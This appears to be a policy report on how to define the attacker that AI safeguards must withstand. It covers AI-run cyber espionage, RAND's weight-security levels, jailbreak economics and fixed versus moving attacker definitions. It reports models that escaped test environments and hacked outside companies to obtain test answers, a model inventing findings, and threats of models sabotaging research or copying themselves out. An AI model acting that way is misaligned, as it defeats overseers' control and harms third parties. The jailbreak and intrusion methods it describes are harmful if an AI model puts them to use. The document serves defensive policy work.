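Companies also have information they don't publish. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told Congress that six leading developers exchange threat information through a private channel run by their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum. Meserole also asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export-control law allows companies to share.

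Investigators who find an attack may still struggle to tell what part AI played. In *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (2026), a Google analyst announced the first zero-day exploit used by criminals that the team "believe" AI helped develop. Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent had broken into its systems in July 2026 but not which model powered the agent, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

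Stolen accounts make attribution harder. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a hacktivist who for a month used only stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a model and charge the usage to the key's owner. The hacktivist's requests were mixed in with those of the owners.

Companies also tend to publish their most striking cases, which biases the public record in the opposite direction. Anthropic acknowledges that the cases in its September report aren't typical. The record therefore misses many attacks but makes the average attacker look more advanced than they are. This exaggeration matters less than the missing attacks for a reference adversary, which should describe the strongest attacker that safeguards must withstand.

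### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In September 2025 the company noticed suspicious use of Claude Code and traced it to a group it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded.

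Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to attack, using stolen passwords, and deciding which data to keep. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

Security researchers criticised the report because it included none of the technical traces that would let other defenders check it. Critics also pointed out that few of the attacks succeeded and that the group relied mainly on publicly available hacking tools.

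The 80–90% figure also deserves caution. Anthropic based it on the number, speed and pattern of requests, which came faster than any person could type. This shows that software was sending them, but not how much of the thinking people had done when they built it. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have passwords that didn't work. People had to check its results, which added to their share of the work.

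Anthropic named the product but not the model version, and it didn't identify the victims. It could see only what the group did with Claude, so the group may have used other models.

The case is good evidence that a state-backed group can hand most of the routine work to agents. It is weaker evidence about other attackers, because this group was well resourced and built its own software to coordinate the agents. Anthropic predicted that less experienced groups could do the same, and its later reports provide a partial test of that prediction.

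### From preparation to live attacks

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which combined how threatening the user was, how much Claude contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. The share of users rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

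Guru and colleagues acknowledge that part of this rise may reflect better detection. They also included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the sample doesn't represent all misuse. The most common techniques hardly changed between the two halves, and the typical user sought help with 16 techniques in both. Requests shifted modestly from writing malicious software to working inside networks the attacker had already entered. This supports a real increase in risk, though perhaps smaller than the scores suggest.

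The score doesn't measure whether an attack succeeded, either. Someone who built working malicious software could score highly without attacking anyone, so the 56% is not the share of users who broke into something.

Most of these people still did the later stages of an attack without Claude, if they got that far. About two thirds used it to develop malicious software, but only 54 of the 832 (6.5%) used it to move from machine to machine inside a network. Those 54 had higher risk scores on average. The study doesn't compare versions of Claude.

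Technical skill was a poor guide to risk. Its correlation with the rest of the score was 0.28, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation. The espionage group of 2025 received the maximum score of 100, although it used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk users. It stood out because it used software that let Claude carry out one stage after another.

The September report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In most of the cyber operations, AI carried out or coordinated the attack. A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations and had agents rebuild its tools whenever security software detected them. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took login tokens for more than 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates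 set agents to search for software flaws around the clock, and one search produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

People still set the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. Members of the Russian group also stepped in to refine the agents' instructions. All the attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, and Anthropic found no cyber attacks that used its stronger Fable or Mythos models.

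In the cases Anthropic reported, AI seems to have removed the need for a large team. Anthropic judged that the lone hacktivist's campaign would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. One of the undergraduates had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking, so they were hardly novices. The cases therefore support a narrower claim than CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, which summarised the report as evidence that AI had removed the skill advantage of state hackers.

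The September report also addresses part of the earlier criticism, because it includes technical traces for several of the groups. Other companies can look for these traces in their own records.

### What Google found outside its own products

Google's reports from 2026 suggest that attackers' use of AI changed rapidly. In February, Google (2026) described attackers using AI to gather information, write convincing phishing messages and develop malware. By 16 November, Google was announcing in *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) that attackers had moved on to systems that act by themselves. That post also promotes Google's own AI security product, which is a reason to look closely at the cases behind the headline.

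The November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers deploying frameworks in which several agents work together. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that researchers found one system, exploit_agent, on a server that its operator had left exposed. The system was built to study software updates, work out which flaws they fixed, and attack computers that hadn't installed the updates. The server also held stolen data. Google linked a second system, CAIRN, to intrusions against organisations including US aerospace companies, and found a third scanning organisations across Asia for weaknesses.

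The operator of exploit_agent didn't have to direct each step, but seems to have been particularly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, which suggests that a person still chose the targets. Matthews doesn't name the models behind the three systems. Google didn't disclose how many organisations exploit_agent had successfully attacked, and some of the AI-written exploits didn't work. The find is strong evidence that criminals have such systems, but there is little evidence in it of how often they succeed.

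Google also found criminals breaking into companies' cloud accounts and running AI at the companies' expense. Some victims were charged more than $100,000 in a single day, and in the worst cases the total reached $1 million. An attacker defined as having "$100,000, including computing" and "ordinary paid accounts" would be weaker than these criminals. The drafter should set a limit on computing itself and specify whether the attacker can use stolen accounts.

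Counts of copies on the internet also provide evidence about one of these tools, ARTEX, a framework that directs AI through a hacking task. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) warned in October that attackers were using it and similar tools. According to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026), researchers identified 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels by their internet addresses. About 90% first appeared after ARTEX was removed from GitHub, which had hosted it.

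Exposed control panels are an imperfect measure of attacks, because security professionals use such frameworks for legitimate tests, one person can run several copies, and the count misses well-hidden copies. But the figures show that removing the original didn't stop the tool from spreading. A definition that lists the attacker's agent software should therefore keep a tool on the list after its developer withdraws it.

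### Faster attacks or new abilities

Sceptics can fairly argue that most of these attackers are doing familiar things more quickly. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, told Matthews that attackers mostly go after "known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale". Britain's NCSC said something similar about the rise in AI-assisted attacks it saw in the autumn of 2026. Meserole argued in June that the newest models' hacking skills continued a nearly two-year trend and shouldn't have surprised anyone.

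The sceptics seem right about the typical attack. The main exceptions are the zero-days that the Chinese-speaking group found and a previously undocumented flaw that the hacktivist used against at least four websites. These exceptions matter for a definition aimed at strong attackers, but they are too few to show how common such abilities have become.

Faster attacks can still defeat a defence that used to work, even if the method is the same. A company that takes two weeks to install security updates may have been safe from criminals who needed a month to build an exploit, but it isn't safe from a system that builds one overnight. Meserole also expects small water utilities, hospitals and local governments to become targets because attacking them will no longer take much effort.

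The sceptics' argument is therefore a good reason to change a definition by raising the number of attempts and shortening the time the attacker needs, but a weaker reason to add new methods of attack.

### When nobody is behind the attack

The attack on Hugging Face doesn't fit the definitions considered so far. OpenAI (2026) explained that its own models, which it was testing with reduced safeguards, had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test. No malicious user was involved, so a definition that includes only people and their tools wouldn't cover it.

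The model itself should be included as an attacker even if it meant no harm, because the nuclear rule defines attackers mainly by what they can do, and an intrusion aimed at a better test score can do as much damage as one aimed at espionage. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident partly to misalignment (a model pursuing something its developers didn't intend) and partly to gaps in the safeguards on internal tests. Better safeguards on a public product would not have helped prevent the intrusion.

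A better objection is that using a single definition could lead people to confuse two kinds of defence. Refusals and account checks protect against users, while a model acting by itself has to be contained and monitored. The drafter can avoid this by writing a second definition: the developer's most capable internal model, with its safeguards reduced as far as they ever are in testing, the network access it has at work, and no human help. This definition would stay current because it refers to whatever model the developer has at the time.

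The second definition should also cover harm to outsiders. Hugging Face was the victim here, so a rule that protected only OpenAI's own weights would not have covered the attack.

### Whether attackers are saving their best jailbreaks

If capable attackers are waiting for better models, past cases would understate the adversary even if every attack were public. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that some attackers probably are waiting. Using a jailbreak makes it easier for the developer to discover and block, so an attacker who expects a jailbreak to work on future models may save it until those models can do more.

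The post sets out this choice in a simple model. Suppose the chance that a jailbreak still works halves every *h* months, the model's abilities double every *τ* months, and each doubling adds the same amount of value for the attacker. If using the jailbreak today is worth 1, the expected value of waiting *w* months is:

value = 2^(−*w*/*h*) × (1 + *w*/*τ*)

The first part is the chance that the jailbreak still works, and the second is what it would be worth. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time to wait:

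best wait = *h*/ln 2 − *τ* (or zero, if this is negative)

Waiting therefore pays only if the half-life *h* is longer than about 0.69 times the doubling time. The post uses a doubling time of 4.3 months, which puts the threshold at about three months:

| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best wait | Expected value, compared with using it now |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | None | – |
| 3 months | Less than a day | About the same |
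| 6 months | 4.4 months | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 13 months | 1.9 times |

The answer depends heavily on the half-life, which the post doesn't measure. It cites an estimate of about five years for zero-day exploits, but jailbreaks of closed models probably don't last nearly as long, because a developer can change its classifiers without waiting for users to install anything. One system could be jailbroken through a publicly known weakness, but UK AISI's experts needed a new jailbreak for another system released only six months later. A secret jailbreak might last longer than a public one, but outsiders can't observe how long.

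Impatience also makes waiting less attractive. If an attacker values money half as much when it arrives six months later, a jailbreak with a six-month half-life is worth no more to them than one with a three-month half-life would be to a patient attacker. The best time to wait then falls from 4.4 months to almost nothing. Criminals who need income, or who might be arrested, have good reason to act now, while an intelligence agency can wait.

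Open-weight models weaken the argument further. If they stay about five months behind closed models, they improve at the same rate, and the attacker can use them without a jailbreak. A jailbreak then adds only the difference in value between the closed and open models. Under the post's assumption that each doubling adds the same value, this difference stays constant, so the attacker gains nothing by waiting. If value instead doubled along with the model's abilities, the attacker would gain by waiting whenever the half-life was longer than the doubling time.

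The public cases give the argument little direct support. Anthropic found no cyber attacks that used its Fable or Mythos models, which would fit with attackers saving their jailbreaks. But the safeguards on those models may have worked, or Anthropic may have missed some attacks. One Russian-speaking criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed every time. The group clearly wanted a stronger model, but it kept attacking companies with the models it already had. The Chinese espionage group also used its Claude jailbreak in 2025 instead of saving it, though it may have had a better one.

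The post also argues that many skilled hackers may not have tried to jailbreak models, because the models weren't yet useful enough for their work. They could start once a model can do something they need, and they might do much better than the attackers seen so far. This argument seems more convincing than the one about hoarding jailbreaks, since it doesn't require attackers to wait or their jailbreaks to keep working.

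A drafter shouldn't weaken a definition because nobody has yet seen an attack as strong as the definition assumes. If it covers state-backed groups, the drafter could reasonably assume that they hold at least one universal jailbreak the developer doesn't know about and will use it when a valuable enough model appears. Ordinary criminals have less reason to wait, so recent cases are a better guide to what they can do, provided the drafter treats those cases as a minimum.

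## Defining the attacker who wants to steal the model weights

A developer can't recover from the theft of a model's weights. The thief can run the copy without the developer's safeguards, later fixes don't reach it, and nobody can take it back. After a jailbreak, by contrast, the developer can block it, close the accounts that used it and retrain the classifiers.

Because one successful theft is enough to lose the weights, a definition of the attacker has to include the number of attempts as well as the level of skill. RAND scored attacks by the chance that a single operation succeeds, and warned that the overall chance is higher if there are many operations. Suppose a developer faces 20 serious attempts during a licence, each with a 3% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. Nobody knows the true figures, and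 attempts on the same network aren't fully independent. But AI assistance could raise the total risk by letting more groups try, even if no group became more skilled.

Stealing a model is also much cheaper than training one. RAND cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while it budgets at most $10 million for a standard state operation (OC4). The thief then needs only enough computing power to run the model and some knowledge of its design, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights.

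### RAND's nine categories and five security levels

RAND identifies 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories ranging from running unauthorised code to breaking into buildings and recruiting staff. Strong defences in one category don't make up for weak ones in another, so defences based on a definition that omits a category would leave the thief a way in.

RAND matches each of its five levels of attacker with a security level (SL) and lists the measures a developer would need at that level. Each security level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

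| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Regular software updates, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic professionals (OC2) | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Access to weights only through restricted software, two independent layers of security |
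| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers (OC4) | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | Weights on an isolated network except when serving customers, eight independent layers |

To build these levels, RAND's researchers scored how feasible each vector was for each attacker, from 1 to 5. They then assigned each defence to the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 for the vector it counters. This rule makes the levels easy for a drafter to update. If AI raises a criminal syndicate's score for some vector from 1 to 2, the defence against that vector moves down into SL3.

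RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND cautiously describes an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations, and it concluded in 2024 that reaching SL5 was not yet possible.

Most of the analysis also assumes that the attacking state is foreign and works in secret. RAND warns that weights are much harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services use state power against organisations within its borders. A definition that covers states should therefore specify whether it includes the developer's own government.

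### The SL5 Standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI companies, has started to turn the top level into a standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an adversary taken almost directly from RAND's OC5. This adversary is comparable to 1,000 people who have expertise years ahead of public knowledge, years to spend on the operation and a budget of up to $1 billion. It can also use infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades.

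The standard is mainly for a developer close to fully automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a developer to get more value from the research its models do internally than from selling access to them. That would make it easier for the developer to accept the standard's main requirement, a network with no outside connections. Inside this network, the weights are kept in enclaves that run only tested and signed code. The link out of each enclave is too slow to transfer the weights in a useful time, and larger transfers must go on encrypted physical media. The buildings follow US rules for facilities that hold intelligence secrets, and two authorised people must always be present in the inner zones.

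Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. It leaves most other controls and some hard questions to later versions. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can reliably detect malicious content in training data. They are also unsure whether a developer can secure long-distance links between sites against a state attacker. If not, training one model across several sites may be impractical.

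The description of the adversary covers people, money, time and infrastructure but doesn't mention AI models. The phrase "years ahead of the public state of the art" could include them, and it has the advantage that the attacker it describes gets stronger as public knowledge advances. But it doesn't help testers much, because nobody outside a few governments knows what tools such an attacker has. This attacker is already at the highest level, but a developer who took the description literally might prepare for 1,000 people working without AI.

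Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned or compromised model that sabotages research or copies itself out as a distinct kind of insider threat. They postpone measures specific to it because defences against states would already cover much of the problem. This reasoning is convincing for the isolated network and the narrow link, which would hinder a model as much as a person. It is less convincing for staff vetting, which relies on checks, such as interviews with former colleagues, that can't be applied to a model.

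The standard also expects models to write and run research experiments on the isolated network, but in confined environments outside the enclaves. The draft dates from March 2026. That August, *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped internal testing and hacked outside companies, which is a good reason to give these measures higher priority.

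### What AI assistance changes for a thief

The evidence from exploit development and network intrusion applies much more to some of RAND's categories than to others. The table below gives RAND's count of attack vectors in each category, and its last column is a rough judgement based on the tests and attacks of 2026.

| Category | Vectors | Likely effect of AI assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Large, because models can find and exploit flaws |
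| Compromising credentials | 4 | Large, because agents can make many attempts |
| Undermining access controls | 4 | Large for flaws in code, otherwise small |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Large, because agents can search for mistakes in its set-up |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Uncertain |
| Hard-to-get access to data or networks | 3 | Mostly small, because it often takes special equipment |
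| Physical access | 7 | Small, because someone has to go there |
| Supply chain | 3 | Large for software, small for hardware |
| Human intelligence (recruiting, pressuring or planting people) | 5 | Small, because a person has to cooperate |

The first four categories contain 15 of the 38 vectors. RAND's experts agreed most closely on these categories in 2024, so a drafter has a fairly solid baseline for measuring what AI has added since.

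People remain a weak point whether or not the attacker has AI. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked experts how attackers might steal the techniques and know-how behind AI models. The experts rated theft through people as highly feasible for every level of attacker, including amateurs. Know-how can leak in a conversation, but weights are harder to leak because no employee can memorise them and a developer can keep the very large files on a few guarded servers. A thief who can't get the weights may settle for the know-how, so the definition of the attacker should specify which of the two it covers.

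The size of the weights also allows a defence that doesn't depend on how clever the attacker is. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte and the only link out of the enclave can't physically carry more than 100 kilobytes a second. Copying them out would take about 116 days. GPT-6.2 Astra took over a test network in about five hours, but an attacker using it would still have to go unnoticed throughout the copying. The earlier GPT-6 Astra showed almost no improvement in evasion over its predecessor in tests, which makes this kind of limit more attractive.

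Some of RAND's experts thought that limiting the rate at which data leaves would be ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use, while others thought it extremely useful and nearly free of cost. The limit is easier to apply to a model that a developer uses only internally, because a model that serves millions of customers has to send out a lot of data. Thiergart and colleagues haven't yet set a figure for the limit, which will depend on the size of the model.

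### Whether criminals now belong a level higher

Several findings from 2026 suggest that a criminal group with a strong model belongs at OC4 instead of OC3. In September, Anthropic reported a case in which a lone attacker did the work of a team. Criminals can also download GLM-5.3 and easily get past its safeguards.

RAND requires four independent layers of security at SL4 partly because states have large numbers of zero-days, or unknown flaws. But the Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates found more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. Having many zero-days is therefore becoming a poor way to tell states from criminals.

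An OC4 operation also has more people, more time and a state's infrastructure, none of which a model supplies. A state can place an agent in a company or promise to protect one who gets caught. As far as the public record shows, the criminals who used AI in 2026 broke into ordinary companies, and none of them had to get past a network built to SL3.

For now, a drafter should treat a criminal group with the best open-weight model as OC4 for attacks on software and as OC3 for everything else. A developer that wants to stop criminals would then adopt SL4's software defences now, without having to meet the rest of SL4's requirements. RAND recommends this kind of adjustment.

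A controlled comparison could show whether the split is right. Testers would build a copy of a developer's network secured to SL3, with dummy weights and a working security team. Ten professionals with OC3's time and money would attack it using the best open-weight model without safeguards, and a similar team would attack it without AI. If only the team with AI stole the dummy weights, and did so repeatedly, criminals would belong a level higher for software attacks. If that team got in faster but the defenders still caught the attack before much data left, SL3 would remain adequate. Moving criminals to OC4 altogether would also require evidence that AI helps with physical and human routes of attack.

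RAND's SL4 measures already include both automated and manual attempts to take the weights, so the method isn't new. An easier option is to ask experts to rescore the eight vectors that were out of reach for criminals in 2024, but this would only produce opinions. The most convincing evidence would be a real theft by criminals from a developer at SL3, but a regulator can't wait for that.

### Building for an attacker who doesn't exist yet

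Attackers can get a better model every few months, while the strongest defences take years to prepare. Chip makers have to design security features before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory. Thiergart and colleagues found that current AI chips fall short of SL5. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host computer's processor to keep their memory isolated, and the makers of commercial chips don't plan for physical attacks.

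Secure facilities are also slow and expensive to build. Nevo, who led RAND's study of model weights, writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility in 2025 could both make full use of frontier models and defend them against top-priority state operations. Nevo estimated that full-scale secure facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. The essay recommends starting with small pilot sites that run models but don't train them.

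A developer must therefore design for a forecast attacker. Suppose it orders a secure data centre in December 2026, opens it two years later and plans to use it for many years. AISI's two estimates of how fast the length of models' hacking tasks doubles give very different forecasts:

| Date | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| December 2028 (opening) | 8 times as long | 34 times as long |
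| December 2031 | 180 times as long | 7,000 times as long |

The forecasts differ by a factor of four when the building opens and, three years later, by a factor of nearly 40. Both rates may also be wrong, since they describe progress only up to early 2026. Nobody can predict an attacker's software skills well enough to design a building around them.

Developers can avoid much of this uncertainty if the parts of their security that are slow to change rely on defences that don't depend on the attacker's software skills. An isolated network, a narrow link and a rule that two people must be present should remain mostly effective against a much better model. Developers can then replace the software and monitoring as attackers improve. Chips are the difficult exception because they take years to design and also contain code in which a future model might find flaws, so an error in the forecast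 would probably do the most harm there.

Overestimating the attacker can also lead a company to disrupt its own work unnecessarily. RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would most disrupt productivity and collaboration. Nevo therefore recommends developing the tools for SL5 without necessarily using them all at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise advise companies that may eventually need the highest levels to start planning now for the measures that take longest to implement.

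The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* aims for US developers to be able to switch on SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. That would be much faster than several years, but six months is still longer than the five months that criminals typically wait for an open-weight model with a new capability. A developer that waited for a competitor's release before deciding could finish after the new attackers had arrived, and a state might be ready even sooner. Developers should therefore base the decision on forecasts or tests of unreleased models. The Task Force thinks that, on the current path, SL5 will probably arrive only after AI can automate AI research.

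### Thefts on record and the security developers have

RAND found that the weights of at least one leading model, and possibly a second, had leaked irreversibly, citing the leaks of Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Meta had already given its weights to outside researchers, and Mistral had given its model to a customer, so neither leak required anyone to break into the developer's network. The leaks are good evidence that a developer can't recall leaked weights, but they are little help in judging how well a guarded model would withstand an attack.

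There is no publicly confirmed case of hackers stealing the weights of a closed frontier model. That is only weak reassurance, because RAND notes that advanced attackers usually go undetected for years, and officials told its researchers that the public never hears of most major state attacks. The US agencies' September warning about Chinese companies concerned distillation, which does not involve taking the weights, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

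In two other incidents, people obtained valuable secrets from leading AI companies. *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design. In September 2026, researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI and reached its private code, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). They were testing security, and reaching the code doesn't mean they could have copied the weights. Still, the attack shows why a developer needs to plan for thieves who use a competitor's model.

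The newest evidence on developers' defences comes from a Financial Times article of 4 December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays its main finding that two people familiar with security reviews put both companies at or just below SL3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) describes both as below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said they are "not even fully" at SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems.

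The objection is fair, since outsiders can easily miss defences that a company keeps secret. But Anthropic itself agrees with the reviews about states. Faisal recounts that in an August risk report, the company described sophisticated insiders, and state attackers using new chains of zero-days, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no frontier developer could stop such attackers, though it was investing heavily in stopping them.

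Developers had promised even less in 2025. Nevo found that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures for models with comparable risks. Nevo thinks companies promise so little because a company bears only part of the harm from a theft and loses ground to competitors if it alone spends heavily on security. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do much more and should be required to.

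Most coverage of the reviews treated SL3 as good enough against criminals. That was reasonable when RAND defined the level in 2024, but it is doubtful for software attacks if criminals can now find zero-days with an open-weight model. Anthropic's exclusion has a similar weakness, because it associates new chains of zero-days with states. The company has promised to stop non-state attackers, which would include a criminal group that used such a chain, but it says its safeguards can't stop a state that uses one. A definition of the attacker should therefore describe the methods that the safeguards must withstand, whoever uses them.

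## Choosing between a fixed definition and one that moves

A fixed definition describes the attacker in wording that stays the same until somebody rewrites it. An indexed definition refers to something that changes by itself, such as the best model publicly available on the day of the test.

Drafters have five main options. They can fix the attacker's people, hours and money, or fix those and also give the attacker the best AI model of the day. They can assume that the attacker has the regulated model itself, or that the attacker is the strongest state. They can also leave the attacker out and limit the harm instead. Each option has a serious flaw, but a combination works fairly well. It fixes the attacker's resources and aims, and the regulator updates the attacker's AI model for every test.

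### Fixing people, hours and money

RAND's five levels of attacker and the SL5 Task Force's adversary are fixed definitions. Their great advantage is that a developer knows years in advance what its safeguards must withstand. At the lower levels, testers can also hire people who roughly match the description.

Fixing the attacker's resources is a problem because the same resources buy more whenever AI improves. Suppose the definition gives the attacker $10,000, RAND's budget for a single professional (OC2). At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, that pays for 100 hours of an expert's time. The AI Security Institute estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to take over The Last Ones, a weakly defended network, so the money covers about five takeovers. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run through the much harder Zero Energy network cost about $50, so $10,000 would pay for about 200 runs at that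 price.

This comparison is very rough. The $50 was for the best run, and at the median cost of $168 the same money would pay for about 59 runs. The experts' hours and the model's runs are for different networks, so they don't measure the same work. The model also started with a foothold, no safeguards and no security team to evade. The price of its runs leaves out an attacker's other expenses, such as servers and the time of whoever picks the target. Against a real company, 200 runs would not be 200 independent chances, because an approach that fails once may keep failing, and repeated attempts attract attention.

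Comparing models with one another is safer, since they all faced the same test. Using the median costs that Constantin reports, the budget would have bought the following:

| Model | Released in 2026 | Zero Energy takeovers for $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | None in AISI's tests |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | About 23 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | About 59 |

If a regulator had defined the attacker by a $10,000 budget in July, the same definition would have described a much stronger attacker by November. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra's successful attacks on real software were substantially cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol's, assuming both models cost the same per token.

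A fixed budget is still useful for comparing models on any one day. At FAR.AI's July prices, $10,000 would have bought about 170 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 but probably not even one for Claude Fable 5. *AI Security Leaderboard* explains that the price for Claude Fable 5, more than $14,000, was only a statistical lower bound. A regulator would want to know about such a difference between models.

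### What happens to the results when the attacker stands still

Testing every new model against the same attacker can also mislead a regulator about which models are safe. The capability-gap formula from Panfilov and colleagues shows how. With an invented slope of 1.5 and an intercept of 0, it becomes:

log-odds of success = 1.5 × (log-odds of attacker's score − log-odds of target's score)

If an attacker and its target both score 0.62, the gap is zero and the attacker succeeds 50% of the time. Suppose developers then release better models, until the newest target scores 0.85 while the attacker still scores 0.62. The log-odds of the attacker's and target's scores are 0.490 and 1.735, so the gap is −1.245. Multiplying by 1.5 gives −1.87, which corresponds to a success rate of about 13%.

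An attacker who improves as fast as the models keeps a gap of zero and so succeeds half the time. But that attacker can also go back to the first model, which still scores 0.62 and remains on sale under its original licence. With that model, the gap is +1.245 and the attacker succeeds 87% of the time.

| Score of the newest models | Fixed attacker against the newest model | Improving attacker against the newest model | Improving attacker against the first model |
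|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.70 | 37% | 50% | 63% |
| 0.78 | 24% | 50% | 76% |
| 0.85 | 13% | 50% | 87% |

In this example, developers' safeguards never improve, because the intercept that represents them stays constant. A regulator who always used the fixed attacker would still see the success rate fall from 50% to 13%, and might conclude that the safeguards had greatly improved. Real attackers do as well as ever against new models and much better against the old one. The regulator also wouldn't notice that the old model had become easier to attack, unless somebody tested it again.

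Panfilov and colleagues advise developers to re-evaluate their deployed systems whenever someone releases a substantially stronger open-weight model.

The reassuring fall for new models is less certain than the weakening of the old one, because it depends on more capable models being harder to jailbreak, and AISI's results hardly support that. A fixed attacker might therefore give the regulator noisy results rather than steadily reassuring ones. The example also assumes that nobody updates the old model's safeguards, but the developer of a closed model can.

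The same arithmetic shows how much stronger the safeguards would need to be under a fixed definition. The first model's safeguards would need an intercept of −1.87 instead of 0 to hold an attacker who scores 0.85 to a 50% success rate. An attacker as able as the model would then succeed only 13% of the time on the day the licence is issued. A regulator willing to tolerate a 50% success rate at the end of the licence should therefore require a rate of no more than 13% at the start.

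This is a reasonable way to make a fixed definition last longer, but it requires the regulator to predict how good attackers will become. AISI has had to raise its own forecasts repeatedly this year, according to Thesis9. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote of Zero Energy, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

### Adding the best model available on the test date

A regulator can avoid this distortion by keeping the people, hours and money fixed and letting the testers use the best AI model available at the time of the test. The definition then keeps up with AI progress without an amendment, and a fall in the success rate is much more likely to mean that safeguards have improved.

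None of the leading developers' descriptions of attackers specifies whether the definition is fixed or moves. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard comes closest, because it refers to state-of-the-art safeguards and readily accessible jailbreaks, both of which change over time.

"Best" and "available" both need definitions. The best model for hacking may not be the best for jailbreaking, and availability depends on who the attacker is. In early December 2026, anyone could pay to use GPT-6.2 Astra with its full safeguards, and Thesis9 notes that approved security users could get a version with fewer refusals. Criminals could download Kimi K3.1 Pro and remove its safeguards, or buy access to closed models from what the NCSC, quoted by Martin, calls "illegal API resellers". A regulator who wrote only "the best available model" would let developers choose whichever of these suited them.

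A bigger weakness is that the definition stops moving on the day of the test, so the resulting licence assumes an attacker whose tools never improve. In July 2026, the strongest open-weight model was Kimi K3. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), which examines whether countries can rely on foreign AI, reports that Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. A regulator that gave its testers Kimi K3 that month would have had a fair picture of criminals' tools, but by November criminals could download the much stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro.

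Using the best closed model with its safeguards switched off would have kept the test current for longer. If a better closed model appears after two months, and criminals wait another five months for an open-weight equivalent, the test covers them for about seven months. If they have a working jailbreak for the new closed model, the test covers them for only two months.

### Giving the attacker the regulated model

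This option works better as a level of ability, where the attacker has a tool as capable as the model that the safeguards protect. Taken literally, it makes little sense, because someone with an unguarded copy of a model has no reason to jailbreak or steal it.

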